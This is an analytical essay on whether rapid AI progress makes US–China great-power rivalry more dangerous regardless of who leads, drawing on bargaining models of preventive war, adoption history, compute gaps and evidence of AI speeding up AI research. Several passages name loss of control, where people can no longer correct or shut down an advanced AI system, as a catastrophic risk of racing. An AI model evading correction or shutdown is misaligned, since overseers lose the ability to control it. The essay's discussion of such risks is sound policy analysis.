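# Does Rapid Technological Change Make Great-Power Rivalry More Dangerous, Whoever Leads?

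## The claim and the view it opposes

Great powers are states strong enough that a war with one of them could reshape the international order. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) traces the idea that such states fight because one grows faster than another back to Thucydides, who wrote about Athens and Sparta in the fifth century BC. In a more recent version of the idea, some analysts hold that fast progress in economic and military technology makes war or catastrophe between rival great powers more likely whether one side pulls ahead, the other catches up, or neither wins. Others hold that a clear and lasting leader makes rivalry safer, in which case the concern is who leads and by how much. The main current case is the competition between the United States and China over artificial intelligence (AI).

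The claim covers both wealth and weapons because AI affects them at the same time, whereas a new class of battleship mainly changes a navy. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI developer OpenAI, sorts AI's effects into those on deterrence and the use of force, on the resources behind national power, and on states' ability to understand and adapt to their surroundings.

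Much of the present argument is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most mental work at least as well as skilled people. One such system could do a firm's accounts, check its lease, fix its website and plan its office move, each about as well as the specialist the firm now pays. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any person in nearly every field. Chess offers an example in one narrow domain, where a phone can beat a person with moves that make little sense to them at the time. AGI might lead to superintelligence quickly through an intelligence explosion, which is rapid progress that feeds on itself because AI does the research that improves AI.

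Experts disagree widely about when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a volume from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, contains very different timelines. Miles Brundage, who writes on AI policy, predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. The political scientist Sarah Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years off.

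### Speed, gap and leader

Discussions of technology rivalry often conflate how fast the technology changes, how large the gap between the rivals is, and which state leads. Amodei describes the speed in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, observing that AI models went in four years from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the AI company that Amodei runs, addresses the gap, putting the best American systems at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones in May 2026. The three factors are separate, since change can be fast while the rivals stay level, or slow while one is far ahead, and either state could be the leader.

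The three do interact, though, which probably explains some of the confusion. The philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, think a century's worth of technological progress in a decade is likely if developers keep scaling up AI without a collective agreement to slow down. At that pace, a state one year behind would lag by what used to be ten years of progress. The 12 to 24 month lead that Anthropic would like the United States to hold would equal ten to twenty years of progress at the old pace. But a follower who closed a one-year gap would also make up ten years of progress at that pace. Faster change therefore makes a lead of a given number of months more valuable, but it also makes every state's position less settled.

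The phrase "whichever side leads" has two readings once speed, gap and leader are separated. Let R(s, g, l) be the chance of catastrophe over the whole transition, given a speed s, a gap g and a leader l. On the strong reading, R rises with s and does not depend on g or l, so the leader's identity and margin make no difference. On the weak reading, R(fast, g, l) is greater than R(slow, g, l) for every g and l, so faster change adds risk whoever leads and by whatever margin, though the risk is not equal in every case.

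One convincing case in which a wide lead was safer than a narrow one would refute the strong reading but not the weak one. Fast change under a clear leader could be safer than fast change between equals and still be more dangerous than slow change. To refute the weak reading, a critic would have to show that, for some particular leader and margin, fast progress adds no danger or reduces it.

Few people seem to defend the strong reading when they state their view in full. In 2023, Harvard International Review's *A Race to Extinction* called who is ahead in AI "not the most important question", and quoted the defence analyst Paul Scharre's remark that the technology endangers the winners of a race as well as the losers. Neither statement implies that winners and losers face equal danger. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*,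 base a policy on a similar idea. They regard an all-out race, driven by hopes that whoever reaches AGI first will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage, as a serious security risk to the United States. They advise giving priority to avoiding disaster on the way to AGI "regardless of the course it takes", and they distinguish this from both winning the race and slowing it.

A government could also accept the weak reading in full and still race. The weak reading compares fast with slow change at the same gap, but governments rarely get to choose speed and gap separately, since the usual way to open a lead is to go faster. R(fast, wide lead) could well be lower than R(slow, narrow lead) even if the weak reading is true. In practice, the two camps disagree about how much danger speed adds, how much a lead removes, and whether the lead lasts long enough to matter.

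### What counts as more dangerous

Most of this literature is about the danger of war between great powers. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) note that researchers on AI and war have focused almost exclusively on such wars, on the grounds that a confrontation between nuclear-armed adversaries could do the most harm.

Crises short of war also count as evidence of danger, because counting only wars would make some very dangerous periods look safe. Between 1945 and 1962, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union had repeated standoffs, over Berlin and Cuba among other places, and several near misses, but did not fight each other directly.

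Accidents are another danger, and they can happen without anyone deciding to attack. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) measures success in AI competition as the gains minus the losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. The most extreme accident is loss of control, where people can no longer correct or shut down an advanced AI system.

Analysts disagree about whether an accident can start a war. Brundage, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, warns of a "flash war", a military counterpart to the stock-market flash crash of 2010. In this scenario, automated systems on both sides react to one another and do great damage before any human can intervene. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist writing in the same volume, presumes that wars do not start by accident and considers the historical evidence for this strong. But that evidence comes from wars that people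 decided to fight, so it applies only partly to Brundage's scenario.

It matters which outcome a writer means, because the same situation can make one outcome less likely and another more likely. A wide lead might give the leading state time for careful safety testing, which would lower the risk of an accident, but it might also give the trailing state a reason to attack.

### How rivals who would prefer peace come to fight

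Two of the basic mechanisms need no aggressor. One is the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes to be safer make its rival less safe, so the rival responds in kind and neither ends up safer. Kreps, following the political scientist Robert Jervis, emphasises uncertainty, because a state that cannot tell defensive measures from offensive ones assumes the worst. In Kreps's view, AI makes the problem harder because outsiders cannot count progress in code, data and private computing clusters as they count missiles.

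A power shift is a change in how well each side would expect to do in a war, or in bargaining backed by force. It can lead to preventive war, which the attacker starts now because it expects to be weaker later. An older brother acts preventively if he picks a fight this summer because his younger brother will be bigger by next year. A pre-emptive attack is a first strike made because the other side seems about to strike, as when the older brother swings because the younger has already drawn back a fist. Mueller points out that a pre-emptive war may be lawful, while a merely preventive one usually is not.

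Very fast change blurs the distinction between preventive and pre-emptive war. Brundage uses "preemptive war" for a strike meant to stop another state from achieving or deploying an intolerable AI capability, which would usually be called preventive. Even if this is a slip, it is understandable, because Brundage thinks AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months, which falls between the years that normally concern a preventive attacker and the hours that concern a pre-emptive one.

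Mueller also explains why either side might have a motive for a preventive attack. A trailing state might strike because it fears permanent inferiority, and a leading state might strike to preserve its advantage. This is perhaps the simplest argument that the danger of war persists when the lead changes hands, although it does not show how often either state would act on the motive.

Strategic stability is a condition in which no nuclear power gains by striking first or by racing to build more arms. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, sees strategic stability as a real concern during the transition to superintelligence if either the United States or China thinks the other is on the verge of achieving it. Even a mistaken belief would be enough to threaten stability.

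### Three dangers of an AI race

Rendall and colleagues (October 2026) combine these mechanisms in the most developed current version of the claim. They warn that a race between the United States and China to reach AGI or superintelligence first carries three dangers: being overtaken, triggering a war, and losing control of the technology.

At most one state can win the race, and nothing guarantees that it will be the United States. A state that is overtaken might face a rival with a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let one state dominate all others. Because one side's defeat is the other's victory, this danger gives a particular government reason to hesitate before racing, but it does little to show whether the world as a whole becomes more dangerous.

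Both sides face the danger of war. A race would speed up the automation of warfare and leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis. AI is also hard to count or measure, so the rivals could disagree about who is stronger, and each might enter a war expecting to win. Rendall and colleagues are cautious about predicting preventive war, because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack on the rival's AI programme might not work, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed state over apparently harmless research. They still think either country might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, to stop its rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if an intelligence explosion were visibly under way on the other side. Taiwan adds to the danger because it produces a large share of the world's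 advanced chips and its status is already in dispute.

Loss of control is the danger they consider new, and potentially the worst. Racing leaves less time to learn how to make AI pursue the goals its designers intend, takes money and people away from that work, and makes it harder for the two countries to cooperate on it. The least careful developer may then decide the outcome for everyone. Who leads seems to matter less here, because a state that builds a system it cannot control has not gained the system's power. But the leader's caution and the time its lead allows still matter, so even this part of the argument supports the weak reading better than the strong one.

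These arguments concern racing, which is narrower than fast progress. Two states could develop technology quickly while sharing safety research, or slowly while preparing to attack each other. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is currently racing to superintelligence, though they think it might feel compelled to start if the American talk of a race takes hold. Kempkey and colleagues add that whether faster competition in military AI raises the risk of great-power war depends partly on whether the new weapons favour attack or defence.

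### The opposing view

On the opposing view, a close contest is dangerous and a commanding lead removes the danger. Wohlforth (1999), in *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, argued that a world with one dominant power is both durable and peaceful. As *Unrest Assured* summarises the argument, such dominance ends the contest for first place and gives the United States an incentive to manage security around the world. Anthropic makes a similar argument about AI. It wants democracies to secure their lead by 2028 to avoid a "destabilizing neck-and-neck race" with China. It expects a close race to put more pressure on companies to release models without prudent testing, and to make governments hesitate over safety rules for fear of falling behind. It supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety, and thinks they go best when the United States has a large advantage.

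Anthropic makes one argument about the size of the lead and another about who should hold it. The first, about pressure on safety, would apply equally to a two-year Chinese lead. The second, for an American lead, is based on the fear that an authoritarian government would use the most powerful AI for repression and military advantage. Someone could accept either argument and reject the other. Anthropic is also one of the American developers that would be in front, which is a reason to check its reasoning carefully but hardly refutes it.

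In 2024 the AI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made the argument about the gap more specific, arguing that a country with a healthy lead could use it to pause and get safety right during an intelligence explosion. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes China would let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking first, and that Washington would care enough about safety to use the lead for it. They add that an American monopoly could empower a dictator at home. A lead could still be valuable, but its benefit depends on what both governments do with the time.

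### How fast growth could calm a rivalry

Rendall and colleagues see profound dangers in a race, but they also list several ways fast progress might make rivals less likely to fight. Greater wealth could ease tensions and largely remove scarcity as a source of conflict. AGI could help monitor arms-control agreements, and it might be less prone than human leaders to the emotions and biases behind many misjudgements. It might also let countries make commitments they cannot break.

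Abundance helps with quarrels over things that people can make more of, but does much less for a quarrel over rank or over Taiwan. Binding commitments would address a more basic problem. In the bargaining account of war, a deal can fail when the side that is about to grow stronger cannot credibly promise to keep it. But both rivals would first have to trust whatever system enforced the commitments.

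Kreps makes a bolder argument, that faster progress could itself be stabilising. Kreps sees the most dangerous time as the long period before AGI arrives, when states know that something important is coming but cannot tell how close their rivals are. Faster progress would shorten that period. AGI could then help leaders forecast, for example, the economic damage from sanctions or the likelihood that a proxy conflict would escalate, and even partial agreement on such forecasts would give diplomats common ground. But Kreps assumes moderate transparency, with published test results and visible use of computing power. Without it, states would move faster while still not knowing how close their rivals were. Brundage expects fierce competition and rapid change to make crises more likely. The editors of the volume think the disagreement depends largely on whether Brundage is right about competitive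 pressure, and on whether that pressure also makes transparency harder to get.

If the transition lasts T years and carries a constant yearly chance h of catastrophe, the total risk is about h × T, as long as that total is small. Halving T then lowers the total only if h less than doubles, so Kreps's conclusion requires the yearly danger to stay fairly flat as progress accelerates. Brundage gives a reason to expect otherwise. The ideas, military contacts and confidence-building measures that eventually steadied the Cold War nuclear rivalry took a long time to develop, and faster AI doesn't guarantee that governments would develop their equivalents any sooner.

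## How fast a technical lead becomes economic and military power

A better AI model does not by itself change who would win a war. Fast progress can cause a power shift only if a country's economy and army adopt the technology within a few years. If adoption takes thirty years, a rival has time to notice the change, copy the technology and adjust its demands. The danger of losing control of AI does not depend on such wide adoption, because a developer could lose control of a system that no army had bought.

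Several things have to happen before a discovery becomes usable power. Someone turns the discovery into a product that works outside a laboratory. Enough firms adopt it to raise national income, which helps pay for armed forces. The military buys it in quantity. Officers then reorganise units and rewrite doctrine, an armed force's shared ideas about how to fight, so that people know what the new equipment is for. The steps can overlap, and some technologies skip one. The atomic bomb, for example, changed the balance of power without spreading through the civilian economy.

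### Adoption in past industrial revolutions

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that spreading a technology matters more to a state's rise than discovering it. A common account holds instead that a state rises by dominating the newest industries and collecting the profits. Ding focuses on general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which are useful in almost every industry and keep improving for a long time. They raise a country's productivity only once many ordinary firms use them, which took decades in past industrial revolutions. The state that spread the technology most widely gained the most, and how widely it spread depended heavily on how many competent engineers the state trained.

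Ding's example from the late nineteenth century compares Germany and the United States. German firms led the world in chemicals and made most of its synthetic dyes, and German science was stronger than American science. But the United States overtook Britain as the leading economy. Ding credits machine tools and interchangeable parts, which American manufacturers used first for firearms and then for sewing machines, bicycles and farm equipment. A large supply of mechanical engineers helped them do this.

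Electricity took a similarly long time. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but electric motors did not supply half the mechanical power in American factories until around 1920, as the economic historian Paul David showed. Much of the benefit came only when owners rebuilt their factories around the new motors.

Ding's evidence is a handful of cases, all from periods when people did the work of adopting new technology. These cases are a good reason to expect a delay, but they are not enough to tell how long it would be for a technology that might do some of that work itself.

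### Money and organisation in military innovation

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that which states gain from a military innovation depends on whether they can afford it and whether their armed forces can reorganise around it. An expensive innovation that fits existing habits tends to favour states that are already rich and strong. One that requires deep reorganisation can hurt them, because successful organisations are often the most reluctant to change.

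The aircraft carrier is one of Horowitz's cases. Britain's Royal Navy pioneered carriers and came out of the First World War with a clear lead. Between the wars it treated aircraft mainly as support for battleships, and until the late 1930s the planes belonged to a separate service, the Royal Air Force. The American and Japanese navies worked out how to use carriers as the main striking force. Britain had lost its lead by 1941, when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor with six carriers operating together. This was more than twenty years after Britain commissioned its first flat-decked carrier.

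TRENDS's *The AI Technology Race and Great Power Rivalry* quotes Horowitz's general point that the effect of a new technology often depends at least as much on how people and organisations use it as on the technology itself. If Ding and Horowitz are right, the country with the best AI laboratory could lose out to one that is slightly behind in research but better at using the results.

China's government appears to be aiming for something like that. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) contrasts American talk of a race to AGI with a Chinese focus on applications in manufacturing, health care, agriculture and robotics. Beijing's target for 2030 is an AI industry worth $100 billion that creates more than $1 trillion in additional value in other industries. RAND expected China to remain at least a close second to the United States in AI development, which may be close enough on Ding's account.

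### Why AI might be different

The argument for speed rests on AI's ability to do research, including research on AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates that the total thinking done by AI is growing more than 500 times as fast as human research effort, which grows by less than 5% a year because it takes decades to raise and train more scientists. AI contributes little while its total is small, but once that total rivals the human one, overall research effort starts to grow at roughly the AI rate. On this basis, the paper projects a century of technological progress in a decade, even allowing for new ideas becoming harder to find.

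Rendall and colleagues note that the feedback could extend beyond software, with AI also improving the design of AI chips and the capacity to make them. These loops would probably run at different speeds, since a developer can test a new algorithm in days or weeks while a chip factory takes years to build. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, more than half gave at least even odds that technological development would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

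Rendall and colleagues cite sceptics, including James Fearon and Paul Scharre, who reply that even a brilliant idea must still go through procurement and production and be put into practice. Suppose, for example, that a weapon takes five years to invent, ten to develop and buy, and ten more before the armed forces use it well. AI that made invention ten times faster would cut the total from 25 years to 20.5. To cut it to five years, AI would also have to make the other steps more than four times faster.

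MacAskill and Moorhouse could accept this arithmetic and reply that sufficiently capable AI would also speed up the other steps, by running factories and managing projects. The disagreement is then about how much of the later work is thinking rather than waiting for physical processes, such as concrete setting, or for institutional changes, such as senior officers retiring.

### How fast AI is improving

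The most direct evidence on AI doing AI research comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and published its conclusions on 5 November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved on an index of benchmark scores at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

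METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the processing power used to build a model, did not cause the speed-up. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI but considers that share very uncertain. Anthropic's researchers still use the models mainly as assistants. In informal polls, staff estimated that the newest model made them up to 12 times as fast. METR treats these estimates as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals does not speed up a whole company by the same factor.

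The index may also exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. Much of the evidence comes from models that Anthropic has not released. The blogger thezvi concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with the model Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement.

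Even if the doubling at one company is accurate, it falls far short of a tenfold acceleration of technology in general. It concerns how quickly AI models improve on well-specified tasks, which is part of the discovery step. It does support the mechanism that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe, though. METR also saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident about this and had changed its mind several times as more data arrived.

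### The gap between American and Chinese models

Since 2023, every model at the frontier of the research organisation Epoch AI's capabilities index has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts the current gap at about 6.5 months, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*.

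Other estimates compare closed models with open-weight ones, whose parameters anyone can download and run. The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so this is a rough measure of the national gap. The engineer Sebastian Raschka looks up how long ago a closed model first matched each open one. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* reports that, by this method, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot was 64 days behind when its weights came out. On 3 December 2026 it was still the best open model and was 93 days behind. The lag grows by a day each day until someone publishes a better open model, so estimates differ partly because people measured at different times.

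The lag also depends on the skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of four months on general capabilities in May 2026, but six to seven months on cyber capabilities in October. In July, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, put the cyber lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The institute warns that this result does not predict whether open models will match the large jumps that closed models made in April 2026. The two organisations use different tests, so the later figure does not prove that the gap has widened again.

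The gap in ability between a leader and a follower can grow even when the lag in months stays steady or grows more slowly. Suppose a follower starts six months behind and keeps to the old pace while the leader doubles its own. After a year, the leader has made two years of progress at the old pace and the follower has made one, so the gap has grown from half a year of progress at the old pace to a year and a half. The calendar lag has grown only from six months to nine, because the leader now makes the same progress in half the time.

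All these comparisons use publicly available models. METR examined three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October 2026, and Chinese developers may also hold models back. The figures also do not measure military adoption, which is what Horowitz would look at. A seven-month lag between models is weak evidence about which army has better drones or more officers who know how to use them.

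### How copying and theft shorten a lead

Chinese developers have stayed this close with far less computing power. In 2025 Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). The essay finds that copying does more than original invention to help a developer with a tenth of the compute keep up.

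Developers can sometimes copy an advance just from knowing that it is possible. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several other developers followed within months, sometimes using several times less training compute. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. But richer developers can also copy from poorer ones. And even a follower that learned every secret on release day would need perhaps three months to train its own model, while the leader kept advancing.

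Distillation helps the follower more. The term is now used loosely to mean training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which gives the follower some of the benefit of the leader's spending. Epoch AI judges from patchy evidence that this can cut the compute a developer needs several-fold, enough to narrow a tenfold gap but not to close it. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports a compatible estimate from the Institute for Progress, which used a different method. It estimates that America's compute advantage would be worth a lead of about 13 months without distillation, and that distillation cuts that lead roughly in half. China has rejected American accusations that its developers distil "aggressively and maliciously".

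A leader can stop distillation by keeping its best model to itself. This protects the lead but delays the economic gains, because firms can't use the model. If Ding is right that power comes from wide adoption, a government that wants both secrecy and growth has to give up some of one for the other.

Many Chinese developers have made the opposite choice by publishing their weights. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) argues that this helps them, because wide use leads to improvements and then to further use. By March 2026, developers had built more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models. Publishing also immediately gives every rival any advantage in the model itself, and AISI points out that a developer cannot take published weights back.

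Theft could do the same to a closed model. Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, takes up about 1.56 terabytes, which would fit on a portable drive. If the best American models are about that size, one successful theft could wipe out a lead of many months in an afternoon. Rendall and colleagues mention analysts who think espionage could make any AI advantage short-lived. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish gave a related reason for redacting METR's report, saying that an explanation of the speed-up might show other developers how to achieve it.

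The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, four years after the United States, using a copy of an American design that spies had supplied. In *Stalin and the Bomb*, the historian David Holloway estimates that espionage saved only a year or two, because Soviet scientists could design a bomb themselves and the main constraint was uranium supply.

### How scarce chips preserve a lead

Chips limit AI much as uranium limited the Soviet bomb, because a stolen or published model is of little use without hardware to run it. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla's recommended set-up for Kimi K3 lists 64 or more AI accelerators, the specialised chips that run such models. Many organisations could run one copy, but running enough copies to do a country's research, or to serve its firms and armed forces, takes data centres full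 of chips.

The American advantage in chips is much larger than its advantage in models. The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much compute for training AI as China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia holds the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, a standard Nvidia chip. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* concludes that China is short of chips, while Western developers are short of electricity.

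China will find the shortage hard to fix quickly. Huawei lacks high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to fall from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, but it expects Nvidia's lead in computing power per unit of memory to grow from nearly threefold to ninefold over the same period. Software is another handicap. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the programs that developers need for Chinese chips as buggy and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips when they can get them.

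A country that trails in chipmaking can often still use the leader's chips. The Institute for Progress expects the compute available to China to grow from the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s in 2026 to 8.8 million in 2027. American-designed chips would supply about 65% of the 2027 total. Some of these chips are smuggled, and others are in data centres abroad where Chinese firms rent capacity. Washington can also add to China's supply by allowing exports. Exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could make at home until at least 2028 or 2029, according to the Council on Foreign Relations analysis *China's AI Chip Deficit*.

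A sixteenfold advantage in compute has so far produced a lead of about half a year, which suggests that copying currently offsets much of the advantage. Epoch AI nonetheless thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years. It could even widen with the ratio of compute unchanged, Epoch AI says, because a developer with more chips can run more AI researchers. If AI comes to do most of the research, as METR's findings suggest it might, compute would produce new ideas directly, and a rival could not distil ideas that the developer kept internal.

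### Which steps AI could shorten

AI is already shortening the discovery step, at least in AI research. Fields where progress depends on physical experiments will probably gain less at first, because AI can't shorten a fatigue test on a submarine hull.

Cyberattack is the clearest case where a better model could become military power almost at once. It needs no new factory and little new doctrine, because intelligence agencies already have people who do this work. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. Breaking into a well-defended military network is harder, and AISI's tests are only partial evidence that a model could do it, because the simulated networks they use have no active defenders.

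AI could also speed up its own adoption in the civilian economy by rewriting old software, training staff and redesigning how offices work. Electric motors could not help factory owners in 1900 plan new factories. But when Epoch AI tried six current models on real tasks from its own work in November 2026, including the two that lead its capabilities index, none met its standard for an employee. At the present rate of improvement, models may soon meet that standard, and offices would then adopt AI much faster than factories adopted electricity. Hospitals and banks would still have to satisfy regulators and settle who is liable for mistakes.

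AI can draft designs, run simulations and process paperwork, which would remove some of the delay in military purchasing. It cannot yet do much to speed up the construction of shipyards, explosives plants or chip factories, which takes years. Huawei's Horinger site illustrates the pace of physical expansion even with strong state backing. Epoch AI expects it to grow from 81,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028. Capable robots might eventually speed up construction, but manufacturers would have to build them first.

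Reorganising an armed force is probably the hardest step to shorten. AI could write a new doctrine overnight and test it in thousands of simulated battles, but commanders would still have to trust it, practise it with real units and accept that some of them led forces that mattered less under it. The Royal Navy of the 1930s had carriers and people who understood them, but it lacked agreement on what carriers were for, and faster research would not have produced that agreement.

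## Why a fast shift in power can lead to war whichever side gains

Both sides lose something by fighting a war, even the winner. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational governments would ever fight instead of settling. Suppose two states are dividing $100. Either can start a war, which costs each state $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. War is then worth $30 to each side, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. More generally, suppose state A would win with probability p, and fighting would cost the two states a and b, measured as shares of what they are dividing. Both then prefer any settlement that gives A a share between p − a and p + b. Such a settlement exists as long as fighting costs something.

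Showing that a government had something to gain from a war doesn't fully explain the war, because a deal could have brought the same gain with smaller losses. Fearon makes the same objection to the security dilemma as an explanation, since mutual suspicion can explain why rivals arm but not why they fail to reach a settlement.

Fearon found two explanations convincing. One is that states know things about their own strength that their rivals don't, and have reasons to bluff, which matters most when they can hide their programmes. The other is a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides prefer to war fails because one of them would have reason to break it once it was stronger. Fearon also allowed that some prizes might be impossible to divide, but thought this rarely mattered. Robert Powell, a political scientist who built on Fearon's work, replied that states could always draw lots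 for such a prize, with the same odds as a war and none of the destruction. They don't because the loser might not honour the draw, which is also a commitment problem.

Powell also doubted that ignorance explains every war. If it did, learning about a rival should make war less likely. But as the British government became surer of what Hitler wanted in 1939, it became more willing to fight.

### Powell's condition for war

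Powell (2004), in *The Inefficient Use of Power*, worked out when a shift in power must make bargaining fail, and Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) applied the result to several kinds of war. Imagine two states that divide something valuable every year, such as the income from a territory. State 1 is growing stronger. State 2 has to decide whether to attack before that happens. The model uses these symbols:

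- δ is the weight each state gives to next year compared with this year. It lies between 0 and 1, and a patient state has a δ close to 1.
- B is the present value of everything there is to divide, now and in the future. If each year's amount is 1, then B = 1 + δ + δ² + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − δ).
- M1(t) and M2(t) are what state 1 and state 2 could each expect to get by fighting in year t.
- p is state 1's chance of winning a war today, and Δ is the amount by which that chance will rise next year.
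- d is the share of the value that a war would destroy.

State 1 would like to buy state 2 off, and state 2 will refuse anything worth less than M2(t). The most that state 1 can hand over this year is the whole amount, which is 1. From next year on, state 1 could get M1(t+1) by fighting, so state 2 would not believe any promise that left state 1 with less. That limits the credible promise about the future to B − M1(t+1), which is worth δ times as much today. State 1's best offer is therefore 1 + δ[B − M1(t+1)]. Since 1 + δB equals B, the offer simplifies to B − δM1(t+1), and state 2 attacks if fighting is worth more:

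M2(t) > B − δM1(t+1)

Rearranging this, and subtracting M1(t) from both sides, gives Powell's condition:

δM1(t+1) − M1(t) > B − [M1(t) + M2(t)]

The bargaining surplus is what the two states save between them by not fighting. War follows when state 1's power grows by more than this surplus.

A simpler version follows if the winner of a war takes everything that survives it, from then on. In that case M1(t) is p(1 − d)/(1 − δ) and M2(t) is (1 − p)(1 − d)/(1 − δ), so the surplus is d/(1 − δ). Next year M1 rises to (p + Δ)(1 − d)/(1 − δ). Multiplying everything by 1 − δ, and letting δ approach 1 because the states are patient, leaves:

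Δ(1 − d) > d

Suppose a war would destroy a fifth of the value, so d = 0.2, and the two states start with even odds. If state 2 fights now, it can expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of the value each year. If state 1's chance of winning is about to jump by 0.3, it will soon be able to get 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 by force, leaving state 2 at most 0.36. State 2 therefore does better by attacking now. The formula gives the same result, because 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 is more than 0.2. For a single step of 0.06, the formula gives only 0.048, which is less than 0.2. State 1 could then get 0.448 by force next year, leaving up to 0.552 for state 2, so state 2 has no reason to attack.

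In the first case, both states would have been better off sharing equally forever, with 0.5 each instead of an expected 0.4. State 1 would gladly promise that today, but both states know it would break the promise next year.

### What the declining state fears

Fearon points out that in this model a declining state attacks because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, not because it expects an invasion later. Neither state is greedy or mistaken about the other. The rising state asks for more because it can get more, and it would do so under almost any government.

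Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, apply the argument to a United States that is about to get powerful AI well before other countries. Washington could promise not to threaten its rivals' survival, but the penalties that discourage it from breaking such promises today might be too small later. If AI made the American economy many times larger, for example, a sum that now seems ruinous might be trivial. Patell and Guest also point out that a government's intentions can change, which the model leaves out, and that a rival might expect them to get worse as dominance came within reach.

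A forum post, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, focuses on how other states punish treaty-breaking. A state that breaks a treaty today can expect to lose trade and military partners, but one with a decisive strategic advantage could ignore that threat. The post estimates a more than 50% chance that a country would gain such an advantage if it alone developed superintelligence, but gives little argument for the figure. Patell and Guest are more doubtful that AI could give any state that much power.

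The rival only has to believe that power is shifting to have this motive, though. Patell and Guest cite research finding that Chinese military analysts consistently treated the success of AlphaGo, a Go-playing program from the private company DeepMind, as part of American state power. Beijing could therefore see a power shift in a product even if the Pentagon had no plans to buy it.

### Slow shifts and the effect of speed

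Powell doubted that differences in economic growth usually shift military power fast enough to meet the condition. Ordinary growth might change a state's chance of winning by a percentage point or two in a year, and a war that destroyed even a twentieth of the value at stake would do more damage than such a shift. By this reasoning alone, only sudden leaps would be dangerous.

However, political scientist Colin Krainin's *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (2017) showed that slow but persistent shifts can also cause preventive war. A small extension of the derivation shows why. Powell's condition compares this year with the next, but state 2 can look k years ahead. State 1 can hand over at most everything for those k years, after which it will insist on M1(t+k). State 2 therefore attacks if M2(t) is greater than B − δᵏM1(t+k). For very patient states, the outcome depends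 on the total shift rather than the yearly step. Five steps of 0.06 add up to 0.3, which gives 0.24 again and therefore war, although no single step comes close to causing one.

Speed still matters because real governments are not that patient. The table shows how patient state 2 would have to be to attack at the start, given a rise from even odds to a 0.8 chance of winning and d = 0.2.

| Time the shift takes | Least weight on next year, compared with this year, for an attack |
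|---|---|
| 1 year | 94% |
| 5 years | 98.7% |
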